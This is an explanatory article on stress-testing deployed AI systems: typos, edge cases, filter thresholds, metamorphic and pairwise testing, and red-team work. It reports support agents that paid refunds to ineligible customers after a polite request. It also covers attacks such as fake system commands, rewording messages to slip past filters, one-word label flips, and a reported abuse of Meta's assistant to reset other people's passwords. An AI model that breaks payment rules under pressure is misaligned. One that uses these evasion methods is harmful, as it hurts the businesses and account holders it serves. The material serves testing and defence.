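# Adversarial and stress testing of deployed AI models: altered inputs, edge cases and red-team exercises

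## What is a stress test of an AI model?

A stress test of an AI model puts the model under harder or stranger conditions than normal use, to find where it fails. Most of these conditions come from the input, such as a message full of typing errors, a request that falls exactly on the limit of a rule, or a text written to trick the model. A deployed model is one that real people use, together with the filters, tools and software around it. Companies run stress tests on deployed models because ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss these failures.

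An airline might put a chatbot on its website to deal with customers. The chatbot is a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, and it is connected to the booking system so that it can look up a flight or pay out a refund. The chatbot has a content filter in front of it, which is a program that labels text or images as allowed or not allowed, before or after the main model handles them. A content filter that is itself a language model is called a guard model.

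Before launch, the developers measure the filter on held-out data, past messages that they kept out of training and use only for scoring. If it labels 98% of them correctly, that is a fair estimate of its accuracy next week, provided next week's messages are like the old ones. But if only 2% of the messages are harmful, a filter that lets everything through also scores 98%. Similarly, if three in 10,000 messages to the chatbot concern children who fly alone, it can get all three wrong and its score will fall by only 0.03 percentage points.

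Google's developer guide, *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, recommends that a standard test set resemble the inputs the model will receive in the product, and that an adversarial set, used for stress testing, consist of inputs likely to produce a bad answer.

The two scores can differ widely. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the best of the ten on the public prompts, labelled 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. By Young's totals, it also labelled about 90% of the harmful public prompts correctly, so the drop isn't explained by the fact that nearly all the new prompts were harmful. Young suspects, but cannot prove, that public prompts had leaked into the training data. The new prompts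 were also designed to be harder, with the harmful request placed in a plausible business or research setting. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about eight points either way, too small to explain most of the 57-point drop.

### Noise, edge cases and attacks

Inputs can differ from the training data in several ways. The mildest is accidental noise, such as a passenger misspelling "cancelled" while typing in a hurry. Testers imitate this with a perturbation, a small change to an input that should not change the correct answer. Because the correct answer should stay the same, noise is easy to test. The tester compares the model's results on the original and altered messages, and doesn't need an expert to supply the right answer.

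*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-support agents (chatbots that can also act on a company's records) on 668 tickets, many of them for an invented airline. A language model played the customer, and a program checked whether each ticket ended in the right state. The agents resolved 66% of tickets with a plain, cooperative customer. They did worse with all 13 other styles of customer, including one who typed hurriedly, with typos and sentence fragments. They did worst with customers who gave a wrong date or booking and corrected it in their next message. The pass rate with these customers was less than half the rate with the plain customer, often because the agent had already paid out or changed the ticket. Each ticket was tested with only one style of customer, so differences between the tickets may explain part of the gaps in pass rates.

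Users who describe their problem clearly and correctly may be rarer than test designers assume. Of the 13,530 real sessions with coding assistants in *UserSWE* (2026), only 19% opened with a user who was both clear and right about the cause of the problem. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), users who drifted off the subject lowered agents' performance by 29.1% on average.

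The noise can come from the company. CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent* describes an Australian firm whose email about a small price rise gave one subscriber the wrong quantity, 24 rolls instead of 48. When the subscriber wrote back to check, the firm's AI agent apologized for unclear messaging and confirmed the wrong number.

An edge case is a legitimate but rare or extreme input, at or beyond the limits of what the model was built for. Suppose the airline pays compensation for delays of 180 minutes or more, and a passenger writes about a delay of 179. Devanathan and colleagues built pairs of tickets on exactly this boundary. The small difference between the two tickets should change the answer, so a tester who dismissed it as noise would mark correct behaviour as a failure. Someone who knows the rules has to work out the correct answer for each case.

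Sometimes no rule covers a case. When Devanathan and colleagues deleted the decisive clauses from two policies, so that the right course was to leave a field blank or hand over to a human, the typical score dropped by 15 percentage points. On tickets that depended on one of the missing clauses, the agents from six of seven builder models failed every time because they filled the gap from a retired note. Air Canada had a similar problem in real use when its chatbot gave a wrong answer about bereavement fares, which few passengers ever request. The airline argued that the bot was responsible for its own answers. The University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026) recounts that a tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ruled that the company is responsible for its chatbot's outputs.

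Then there are adversarial inputs, which somebody makes on purpose to cause a failure. At the airline this might be a passenger who is owed nothing and sets out to get a refund anyway. Devanathan and colleagues tried two approaches of this sort. When a message contained text dressed up as a system command, no agent paid. When an ineligible customer politely asked the agent to waive the rule, roughly nine agents in ten paid, even where the agent held the rule in its files. (Such a customer may not think of himself as an attacker at all, and the line between pushing one's luck and attacking is not sharp.)

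A tester who tried only the fake command would have judged these agents safe, but a real attacker would have gone on to try the polite request. A fixed test set, a list of inputs that does not change in response to the model or its defences, cannot stand in for an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes method to suit it. How well a model resists one kind of attack is also a poor guide to how well it resists another. *aiXamine* (2026), a large battery of safety tests, compared each model's best and worst categories within a group of tests. The average gap was 47 points for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and 13.6 for inputs that were unusual but not attacks. Testing for attacks therefore involves searching for methods that work, as a persistent attacker would.

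### Validation team, red team, blue team

A validation team checks a model and is independent of the people who built it. Banks know this role well from their supervisors' guidance on model validation. The team assesses whether the airline's chatbot is fit for its purpose at all, and it usually also runs the tests for noise and edge cases.

The red team is the people or programs that try to make the model fail. Some large companies, including Microsoft, have a permanent red team. The blue team is the people who defend and repair the model. When the red team gets an undeserved refund out of the chatbot, the blue team fixes the cause and then reruns the same case after every change, as a regression test.

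Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colours in "red team" and "blue team" to the Prussian army of the early 19th century, whose officers played a table-top war game with blue pieces for their own side and red for the enemy. The phrase "red team" seems to be newer, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates its formal use to the American military of the 1960s, when red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security and had independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, adds a neutral white team that referees the exercise.

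### How a filter decides, and how to count its mistakes

Most filters give each message a score, say 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than a direct yes or no. The airline picks a threshold and blocks any message that scores at or above it. A threshold of 0.5 blocks this message, while 0.7 lets it through. The midpoint is a natural choice but often a bad one, because one kind of mistake may do more harm than the other, or one class may be very rare. Google's machine-learning course explains both reasons using a spam filter.

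The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of harmful inputs that a filter catches:

detection rate = harmful inputs caught ÷ all harmful inputs

The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags:

false alarm rate = harmless inputs flagged ÷ all harmless inputs

Suppose the airline receives 10,000 messages, of which 200 are harmful and 9,800 harmless. With invented but plausible counts, three thresholds on the same filter might give this:

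| Threshold | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, passed | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 49 | 9,751 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 160 | 40 | 294 | 9,506 | 80% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 190 | 10 | 980 | 8,820 | 95% | 10% |

Moving the threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 catches 90 more harmful messages but also blocks 931 more harmless ones. None of the three settings combines 95% detection with 0.5% false alarms. To achieve both, the airline needs a filter whose scores for harmful and harmless messages overlap less. In the middle row, the false alarm rate is only 3%, yet 294 of the 454 blocked messages are harmless, because harmless messages are much more common than harmful ones.

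Real guard models differ widely in this trade-off. In Young's test, Qwen3Guard-8B caught 82.0% of the harmful prompts and failed to pass about 9% of the harmless ones. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B failed to pass only about 3% of the harmless prompts but caught just 21.8% of the harmful ones. Neither rate means much without the other, since a filter that blocks everything has a detection rate of 100%. Both rates also depend on the test inputs. An attacker may be able to get past a filter without changing its threshold, by rewording a message until its score drops below that threshold.

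The usual measure for attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the failure the attacker wanted. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "judge" for whoever or whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another language model. A lenient judge and a strict one will get different rates from the same replies.

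The rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. If a single try works 5% of the time and the attacker may try 20 times, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the tries are independent. Published attack success rates include both single-try and best-of-many figures, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, so the rate alone is not enough to compare two systems.

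### The model alone and the whole system

The attack success rate of a filter on its own is the share of attacks it misses. But the airline cares whether the money leaves the account. A message that gets past the filter still has to work on the chatbot, and even then a rule in the booking system can stop the payment.

The filter and chatbot need to be tested together, because their separate failure rates do not determine how many attacks get through both. If the filter misses 20% of attacks and the chatbot fails against 30%, then 6% get through both, provided that the failures are independent. They may well not be, because a harmless-looking wording can defeat both at once, so the figure could be as high as 20%.

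Devanathan and colleagues' results show how much what is built around a model matters. All their support agents ran on the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but on the airline tickets, the best and worst ways of storing and searching the company's rules scored 13 points apart. Few agents resisted polite pressure, and most of those that did had to go through a checklist of conditions before making any payment. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol by itself could not have revealed these differences.

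*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues on security grounds for testing the whole system. Attackers target the weakest component, whether it is an AI model or ordinary software. Components that are safe separately can fail in combination, and a system with the right controls can be secure even if some of its components are not.

Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions were circulating for getting Meta's AI support assistant to reset the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts. Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected between April 17 and May 31, 2026. According to CyberInsider's *Meta notifies 20,000 Instagram users whose accounts were hijacked* (2026), Meta said that the recovery tool had worked as intended and that the bug was in a separate code path. If so, testing only the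 assistant's replies might have missed the bug. To find it, a tester would have had to check whose inbox received the reset link.

Tests of single parts are still useful. A failed test of the whole system doesn't show which part to repair, and testing the filter or the model alone helps to narrow it down. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to work at both levels, and they criticize current practice because most of it tests only the model.

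## How do testers make slightly altered inputs, and what counts as a failure?

A tester who compares a model's answers to an original and an altered message doesn't have to work out the right answer to either. This avoids what software engineers call the oracle problem, the difficulty of finding a way (an "oracle") to tell whether an output is correct. The general method is called metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced for ordinary software in 1998.

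A tester can check a program that squares numbers without knowing the square of 48.37. She runs the program on 48.37 and on −48.37. The results must be equal, so if they differ, the program has a bug.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a rule as an implication. If a certain relation holds between two inputs, then a certain relation must hold between the outputs. With f(x) for the model's answer to the input x, a rule for paraphrases is:

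if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, then f(x₂) = f(x₁)

Testers asked GPT-4 whether one sentence followed from another, and it answered "neutral", meaning that the first sentence neither implied nor ruled out the second. After they paraphrased the input, GPT-4 answered that the second sentence did follow, so at least one answer had to be wrong.

In 2020 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues built two kinds of test on this principle into CheckList, a method for testing language software. An invariance test makes a change that should not matter and requires the answer to stay the same. For example, a program that sorts airline complaints should put a message about a bag lost in Chicago in the same category when the tester changes Chicago to Dallas. A directional test makes a change that should matter in a known way, so the tester needs to know which way the answer may move but not the right answer. If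 the tester adds "I will never fly with you again" to a review, the program's estimate of the customer's satisfaction must not go up.

Cho and colleagues collected 191 such rules from 44 papers. Most require the model's answer to stay the same after the input is altered. Some require a different answer, for example when the tester swaps "before" and "after" in a question. Others require a shift in one direction, for example that adding an exclamation mark to a review should make its sentiment stronger. The researchers tested GPT-4 and two open models from 2024 on 36 of the rules, and the models broke the rule in 18% of about 560,000 tests.

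The test questions had known answers, so it was also possible to check what the method misses. In about 27% of the tests, the original answer was wrong but the model still passed, often because it made a similar mistake twice. For example, a chatbot that refuses every refund would pass every invariance test because its answer never changes. In about 11%, the original answer was right but the pair of answers still broke the rule, so an accuracy test on the originals alone would have missed these failures. The method therefore works best alongside a labelled test set, or as a stopgap where no labels exist.

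### What testers change, and by how much

Most alterations of text belong to one of a few families, which the table shows on an invented message.

| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | You cancelled my flight and I want a refund. |
| Characters | You canceled my flihgt and I wabt a refund. |
| Words | You scrapped my flight and I want a refund. |
| Paraphrase | I'd like my money back for the flight you called off. |
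| Format | you cancelled my flight and i want a refund |
| Added text | You cancelled my flight and I want a refund. It is raining here. |

Character changes usually imitate typing errors. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) lists four basic edits long used in spelling research: insertion, deletion, substitution and transposition (swapping two letters). Substitutions are more realistic when the new letter comes from a neighbouring key, so that "want" becomes "wabt". Testers also replace letters with ones that look or sound similar. Most of the tests use English, but people who type Chinese or Japanese make different mistakes, such as choosing the wrong character for a sound.

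Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, sort changes to inputs by who is likely to make them. They attribute synonyms and unusual grammar mainly to ordinary users, irrelevant sentences at the end of a message mainly to attackers, and misspellings to both.

Format changes leave the wording alone. A tester can put the whole message in lower case, delete the punctuation, or add blank lines or quotation marks at the beginning and end. A company may cause such changes itself when it moves the chatbot to a new app that formats messages slightly differently.

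To keep changes to text small, testers usually measure them by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. "Cancelled" and "canceled" are at distance 1. "Flight" and "flihgt" are at distance 2, or 1 if the tester counts a transposition as a single edit. Edit distance does not measure changes in meaning. Changing "I can now travel" to "I can not travel" reverses the meaning at distance 1, while a harmless paraphrase may be at distance 40.

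Many studies therefore set the limit in other ways. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) alter a fixed share of the words, from 5% to 30%, by changing one character in each. When testers change whole words, they commonly require a minimum similarity score between the original sentence and the variant. A separate program turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the tester rejects the variant if the two lists differ too much.

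Suppose the airline's chatbot also accepts photos of damaged suitcases. A digital photo is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. Testers who add noise to these numbers limit it with a norm, which measures the overall size of the changes. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single number, and a common limit is 8 out of 255, which is hard to see. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

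The two norms can rank the same changes differently. Turning one white pixel black has a maximum norm of 255, far over the limit of 8, but a Euclidean norm of only about 442. Adding 8 to every number in a photo of 224 by 224 pixels stays within the limit, but its Euclidean norm is about 3,100. Neither norm suits blur, fog or heavy compression, which can change many numbers a lot and still leave the suitcase recognizable. For these corruptions, testers usually define a few levels of severity and report the accuracy at each level.

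### Is the correct answer still the same?

An invariance test is fair only if the altered input has the same correct answer as the original. Chen and colleagues asked people to judge variants from three well-known attack programs. Only 20% to 31.5% were valid, depending on the program. One program changed "love" to "hate" in "I love the way that it took chances", and counted the attack as a success when the classifier changed its label from positive to negative.

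Even a few invalid variants can distort a result. Suppose that altering the inputs changes the correct answer for 100 of 1,000 variants, and that the model fails on 5% of the other 900, or 45. If the model gives the new correct answer for all 100 invalid variants, a tester who still expects the original answers will count them as failures. The reported failure rate is then 14.5%, nearly three times the 5% rate on valid variants.

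Cho and colleagues examined by hand 967 of the rule violations they found and judged 62% to be real faults. Faulty changes to the input were the most common cause of false alarms. For example, their misspelling program turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a review preserves the meaning for most purposes, but it may rightly raise a sentiment score. Other false alarms occurred because the program that compared answers didn't always recognize two ways of saying "unknown" as the same.

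Rerunning failed tests doesn't weed out false alarms caused by invalid variants. When Cho and colleagues ran the failed tests ten times in all, 46% of the false alarms from faulty inputs failed every time, compared with 21% of the real faults. If altering a question changes its correct answer, repeating the test doesn't remove that error, whereas a model's real mistakes often appear in only some runs.

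In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) checked their variants more carefully than most researchers do. They count a variant as valid if the expected answer is unchanged and the question still contains everything needed to answer it. Three experts judged a sample of the riskiest kinds of change, and GPT-5 judged 2,400 pairs by the same rules. The experts and GPT-5 agreed in 94% of cases, and GPT-5 found only five invalid variants. In all five, the change had damaged a word or symbol that the answer depended on, such as "greater than" in a quantitative question. The team had also barred typos from equations, which probably prevented many more invalid variants.

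Zhu and colleagues did not protect numbers in this way, which affected their results on school maths problems. In one analysis of four open models, swapping letters or digits turned a right answer into a wrong one 77% of the time when the swap changed a number, and 33% of the time when it did not. They interpret this as a loss of evidence that the model can't recover. That may be right, but a swap that turns 48 apples into 84 also changes the correct answer, so a model that correctly works with 84 is counted as failing. Part of the drop they report in maths is therefore probably caused by the test's design, though the 33% failure rate when numbers were unchanged suggests that part of it is real.

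Automatic filters can also be too strict. Chen and colleagues point out that a similarity or fluency filter may reject a sentence with two ordinary typos as unnatural, although real users often write such sentences. In their comparison, none of the usual filters matched human judgements of validity well, and keeping the changes small worked better.

### Random changes and the search for the worst one

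A tester can make changes at random and report the average result, or look for the one change that does the most harm. Chen and colleagues did both when they tested how well RoBERTa, a text classifier from 2019, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They made at least 100 misspelled variants of each of 1,000 sentences. At the lightest level of misspelling, RoBERTa labelled 90.1% of the variants correctly on average, compared with 95.3% of the originals. But it got every variant right for only 35.5% of the sentences. At the next level, the average was 84.5%, and the share of sentences with every variant right was 13.5%.

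The average result is the better guide to what happens to a passenger who types badly, because she isn't choosing her mistakes to fool the model. The worst case is the relevant figure for somebody who misspells words to get past a content filter, because he will keep trying until a version works.

A tester who can see the model's confidence can use it to guide the search. She hides one word at a time, notes which omission lowers the confidence most, and alters that word first. With access to the model's internal numbers, she can use its gradient, which estimates how the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input. When Chen and colleagues used confidence scores, the average at the lightest level fell from 90.1% to 71.7%, but the worst-case score was 66.3%, higher than with random changes. They think this is because the search altered only words that seemed important and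 so explored fewer possibilities. A worst-case score therefore reflects only the worst variant found, and a better search may lower it.

### Counting the flips

Suppose a tester takes 1,000 messages and makes five variants of each. The model answers 920 of the originals correctly, and 89% of the 5,000 variants. The fall from 92% to 89% looks minor. But only 780 messages are answered correctly in the original and in all five variants. The other 140 of the 920 flip, which means that the model gets the original right and at least one variant wrong:

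flip rate = (920 − 780) ÷ 920 = 140 ÷ 920 ≈ 15%

The mean doesn't show this because most of the 140 messages fail on only one or two variants, so failures make up a small share of the 5,000 answers. Some variants also turn a wrong answer into a right one, which offsets some of the failures.

Some researchers use "flip rate" for the share of individual variants that flip. Suppose that in each of the five sets of variants, 50 messages go from right to wrong. That makes 250 flips among the 4,600 variants of correctly answered messages, or about 5%. The same results can therefore be reported as 5% or 15%. The 15% figure grows as testers use more variants, so it means little unless they report how many they used.

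Could the drop from 92% to 89% be chance? McNemar's test answers this question for paired results, where the same messages appear before and after the change. It uses only the messages whose result changed. Take one of the five sets, and let b = 50 be the messages that went from right to wrong and c = 20 those that went from wrong to right. (This gives 920 − 50 + 20 = 890 correct answers, or 89%.) If the alteration did no net harm, each of these 70 messages would be equally likely to have moved either way, and about 35 would have got worse. The test measures how far the counts are from an even split:

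(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = 30² ÷ 70 ≈ 12.9

Values above 3.84 occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value as high as 12.9 about three times in 10,000, so the drop is very unlikely to be luck. A test that ignored the pairing and treated the 92% and 89% as results from different messages would give a probability of about 2%, which is much weaker evidence.

However, McNemar's test can miss inconsistency because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If typos made 50 verdicts wrong and corrected 50 others, the test statistic would be zero, although 100 customers would get a different verdict. A tester who cares about consistency should therefore report the number of flipped verdicts as well as the test result.

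### One word that changes the label

*A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) describes how banks that use chatbots for routine questions can have a text classifier check each reply for accidental financial advice before the customer sees it. A team at MIT tested how easily changing one word makes classifiers of this general type misclassify text.

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, used BERT and a smaller version of it, both much smaller than today's chatbots. The classifiers sorted news by topic, film reviews by sentiment (in two collections) and posts by whether they were hate speech. For each word in a vocabulary of about 30,000, the team asked how many correctly labelled sentences it could flip if it replaced any one word in them. They call this share the word's flip capability, κ. The classifier's robustness,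 ρ, is what remains after averaging over the vocabulary:

κ(w) = sentences that the word w can flip ÷ all correctly labelled sentences

ρ = 1 − average of κ over all words

A vocabulary of three words with κ of 0%, 10% and 50% would give an average of 20% and so a ρ of 80%.

Trying every word in every position took 197 hours on a graphics processor for the news data and 115 for one set of film reviews. The most powerful 0.1% of words, about 30, could flip up to 38.7% of the news items and 49.4% of the reviews. Chandler describes this as almost half of all the reversals, but the paper's figure is a share of sentences. It also counts every flip, whether or not the new sentence keeps its meaning. Replacing "wonderful" with "terrible" should flip a film review, so κ alone overstates the weakness.

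To find fair variants, the team tried the 50 words with the highest κ in every position and kept only results that a similarity program scored as close to the original. The attack still succeeded on 82.7% of the news items that BERT had labelled correctly and on 93.5% of the film reviews. For example, the word "online" repeatedly changed the label of business news to technology. Human judges found that 87% of the altered news items and 93% of the altered reviews kept their original label, so invalid variants explain only a small part of the attack's success.

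BERT's ρ on the news data seemed safe at about 91%, even though the attack success rate was 82.7%. Both can be true because ρ averages over all words, including thousands that do little harm, while an attacker needs only one word that works.

The team then added altered sentences to the training data and retrained the classifiers. On the news data, the attack success rate against BERT fell from 82.7% to 33.7%. Chandler compares the 33.7% with 66% for competing methods, a figure that matches the result of retraining with random word changes. The gains were smaller elsewhere. On film reviews, the rate fell from 93.5% to 61.8% for BERT and did not fall for the smaller classifier. Accuracy on unaltered text mostly changed by less than a percentage point.

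### Noise after every letter

In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested much heavier noise on much larger models. They wanted to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot, so they inserted one, two or three invisible characters after every visible one. A human reader sees no difference, but at least half of the characters the model receives are junk. The table gives the share of school maths problems that some of the models solved.

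| Model | No noise | One per letter | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B (thinking) | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

All four models did about equally well on clean text, but under noise one kept most of its ability and another lost nearly all of it. Within a family, larger models did better under noise, and longer problems were harder. Zhuo and colleagues also put a long, irrelevant introduction before each problem. With one junk character per letter, this lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-30B without thinking from 43.4% to 5.2%, but it hardly mattered in clean text.

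The team also looked for the cause. Language models process text in tokens, which are often whole words, and the junk breaks every word into single letters. To test this effect alone, they split clean text into letters without adding any junk. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%, although the smallest Qwen3 model's fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. Large models therefore seem to struggle mainly with separating the letters from the junk. Telling Qwen3-30B (without thinking) that the text contained junk and should be cleaned first raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and showing the model one worked example raised accuracy to 78.8%.

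This tests only insertion, and no passenger types like that. It is still relevant to filters, because attackers may deliberately send them such text.

### How current models cope with noise

Results from 2026 show that ordinary typing errors still make large models somewhat less accurate. Romanou and colleagues altered six multiple-choice tests and, for each family of changes, recorded the drop from the score on the unaltered test to the lowest score within that family. The table gives the average drop across the six tests, in percentage points.

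| Model | Characters and words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding means extra spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the question. It has almost no effect on the large commercial models, but damaged words lower their scores about as much as those of much smaller models. The test is fairly harsh, since each word has a 50% chance of a typo by default and the figures are for the worst change in each family. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 2%. Among the six open models, a single kind of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases, so a company that chooses a model for its narrow lead on clean text may choose the wrong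 one.

The newest large model in these studies is OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Zhu and colleagues gave it 400 questions from four reasoning tests and altered one character in a tenth of the words. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% when they replaced characters with ones from neighbouring keys, and to 85.8% when they swapped letters. With reasoning on high, it fell from 90.5% to 75.8% with neighbouring keys and to 81.8% with swapped letters. They also tried fillers such as "um" and "you know" on smaller models, which did almost no harm.

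Surprisingly, reasoning made the results worse. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. But 400 questions is a small sample for comparing two modes that differ by about six points. Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning slightly helped Claude Opus 4.5, cutting its average loss from 2.8 to 2.4 points. The kind of noise may also matter. With time to reason, a model can remove junk between letters and recover the whole message, but it can't recover a digit that has been replaced with a wrong one.

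Zhu and colleagues argue that a typo does damage by splitting a word into rare tokens, which draw the model's attention away from the rest of the question. Their evidence for this is mixed. In a controlled comparison on 500 maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.2% with keyboard errors and 66.2% with harmless padding of the same length, but 68.2% with swapped letters, which had split the words just as much. Errors typical of scanned documents split words even more but hardly hurt a larger Llama model. Zhuo and colleagues also found that large models read clean text well letter by letter, which a simple version of the theory doesn't easily explain.

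Increasing a model's size reduces failures on altered inputs but doesn't eliminate them. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), heavy typos changed 16.0% of decisions by a model with 0.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 6.0% by one with 9 billion. The type of text also mattered. The smaller model changed at most 3% of its decisions on descriptions of medical cases, which tend to mention the important facts more than once, but 28% on a set of logic-like sentences where every word matters. By the same reasoning, a few typos may be less likely to change the decision on a passenger's long complaint than on a bare "cancel 2nd leg only".

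*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) may offer the most useful result for a company choosing a model. It compared how accurately 41 open models sorted 500 short requests of the kind people make to a digital assistant. Lower case and missing punctuation made practically no difference to accuracy, and swapping neighbouring words lowered it by about two points on average. Typos lowered it the most, by amounts that varied widely between models. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on unaltered requests, at 71.8%, but it lost nearly nine times as many points to typos as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B.

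## How do testers find edge cases?

Testers have to look for edge cases where the rules change or where the model has had few training examples. They can't find one by altering a message and checking that the answer stays the same, because an edge case has its own correct answer.

### Boundary values

The simplest place to look for edge cases is at the limit of a rule. In boundary value analysis, which *Understanding on the Edge* (2026) calls a textbook technique of software testing, the tester first sorts inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, such as delays that earn compensation and delays that don't. The tester then tries the values on either side of each border. If a programmer has written "more than 180 minutes" where the rule says "180 minutes or more", the program mishandles only delays of exactly 180 minutes, so a test with a four-hour delay won't reveal the mistake.

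Testers also try the far ends of the range, and inputs that barely make sense.

| Kind of value | Test for the airline's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Empty | A claim with no flight number |
| Very long | A 40-page complaint with the request on the last page |
| Zero | A delay of 0 minutes |
| Extreme | A booking for 300 passengers |
| Malformed | A flight on February 31 |

A chatbot needs more boundary tests than an ordinary program. An ordinary program compares the delay with 180 minutes the same way every time, but a chatbot may get "180 minutes" right and "three hours on the dot" wrong, so the tester should try each boundary in several wordings. Some rules have no number. If the airline refunds "reasonable" hotel costs, a person has to decide which costs count as reasonable before anyone can test the boundary.

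Language models can write tests for edge cases, but they tend to choose ordinary inputs. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) listed the boundary values that tests of small pieces of code should include. The models' tests covered only 39% of the empty values, 35% of the missing values and 24% of the negative numbers. A company that has a model write its tests should therefore list these cases itself.

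ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), technical specification TS 42119-2, applies general software testing standards to AI. Its example test design techniques include boundary value analysis and equivalence partitioning, which sorts inputs into groups. They also include decision tables, which list combinations of conditions with the right result for each, and branch testing, which follows the different paths through a program's code. Branch testing suits the booking software better than the language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. The specification therefore recommends code-based techniques for the modules beneath the model, and adds separate stages for testing the training data and the model itself.

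No team has time to test every boundary. ISO/IEC tells testers to rank risks by likelihood and severity, and to choose tests accordingly. By this reasoning, the airline should make messages about children flying alone one of its early tests, because a mistake could leave a child stranded, even though such messages are rare.

### Combinations of conditions

Many edge cases consist of ordinary conditions that rarely occur together. If the airline's answer could depend on five factors with four possible values each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. To test them all, an employee would have to work out the right answer to each one.

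Pairwise testing reduces this work by requiring only that every combination of two values appear in at least one test. Five factors form ten pairs of factors, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, or 160 in all. One test covers ten of these at once, so no set of fewer than 16 tests can cover them all. Sixteen are in fact enough. Kacker, Lagergren and Filliben (1991), in *Taguchi’s Orthogonal Arrays Are Classical Designs of Experiments*, print a 16-row plan in which every combination of two values occurs exactly once. With the airline's values filled in, it looks like this:

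| Test | Delay | Passenger | Ticket | Cause | Booked through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 min | Adult | Full fare | Weather | Website |
| 2 | 179 min | Lone child | Discount | Strike | Agent |
| 3 | 179 min | Group | Points | Crew | Partner |
| 4 | 179 min | Infant | Staff | Fault | Employer |
| 5 | 180 min | Adult | Discount | Crew | Employer |
| 6 | 180 min | Lone child | Full fare | Fault | Partner |
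| 7 | 180 min | Group | Staff | Weather | Agent |
| 8 | 180 min | Infant | Points | Strike | Website |
| 9 | 10 hours | Adult | Points | Fault | Agent |
| 10 | 10 hours | Lone child | Staff | Crew | Website |
| 11 | 10 hours | Group | Full fare | Strike | Employer |
| 12 | 10 hours | Infant | Discount | Weather | Partner |
| 13 | Cancelled | Adult | Staff | Strike | Partner |
| 14 | Cancelled | Lone child | Points | Weather | Employer |
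| 15 | Cancelled | Group | Discount | Fault | Website |
| 16 | Cancelled | Infant | Full fare | Crew | Agent |

The plan misses most failures that need three particular values at once. For example, no test combines a lone child, a points ticket and a strike, although each pair appears: the child and the ticket in test 14, the child and the strike in test 2, and the ticket and the strike in test 8. The 16 tests cover 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three values, or a quarter, and a sixteenth of the combinations of four.

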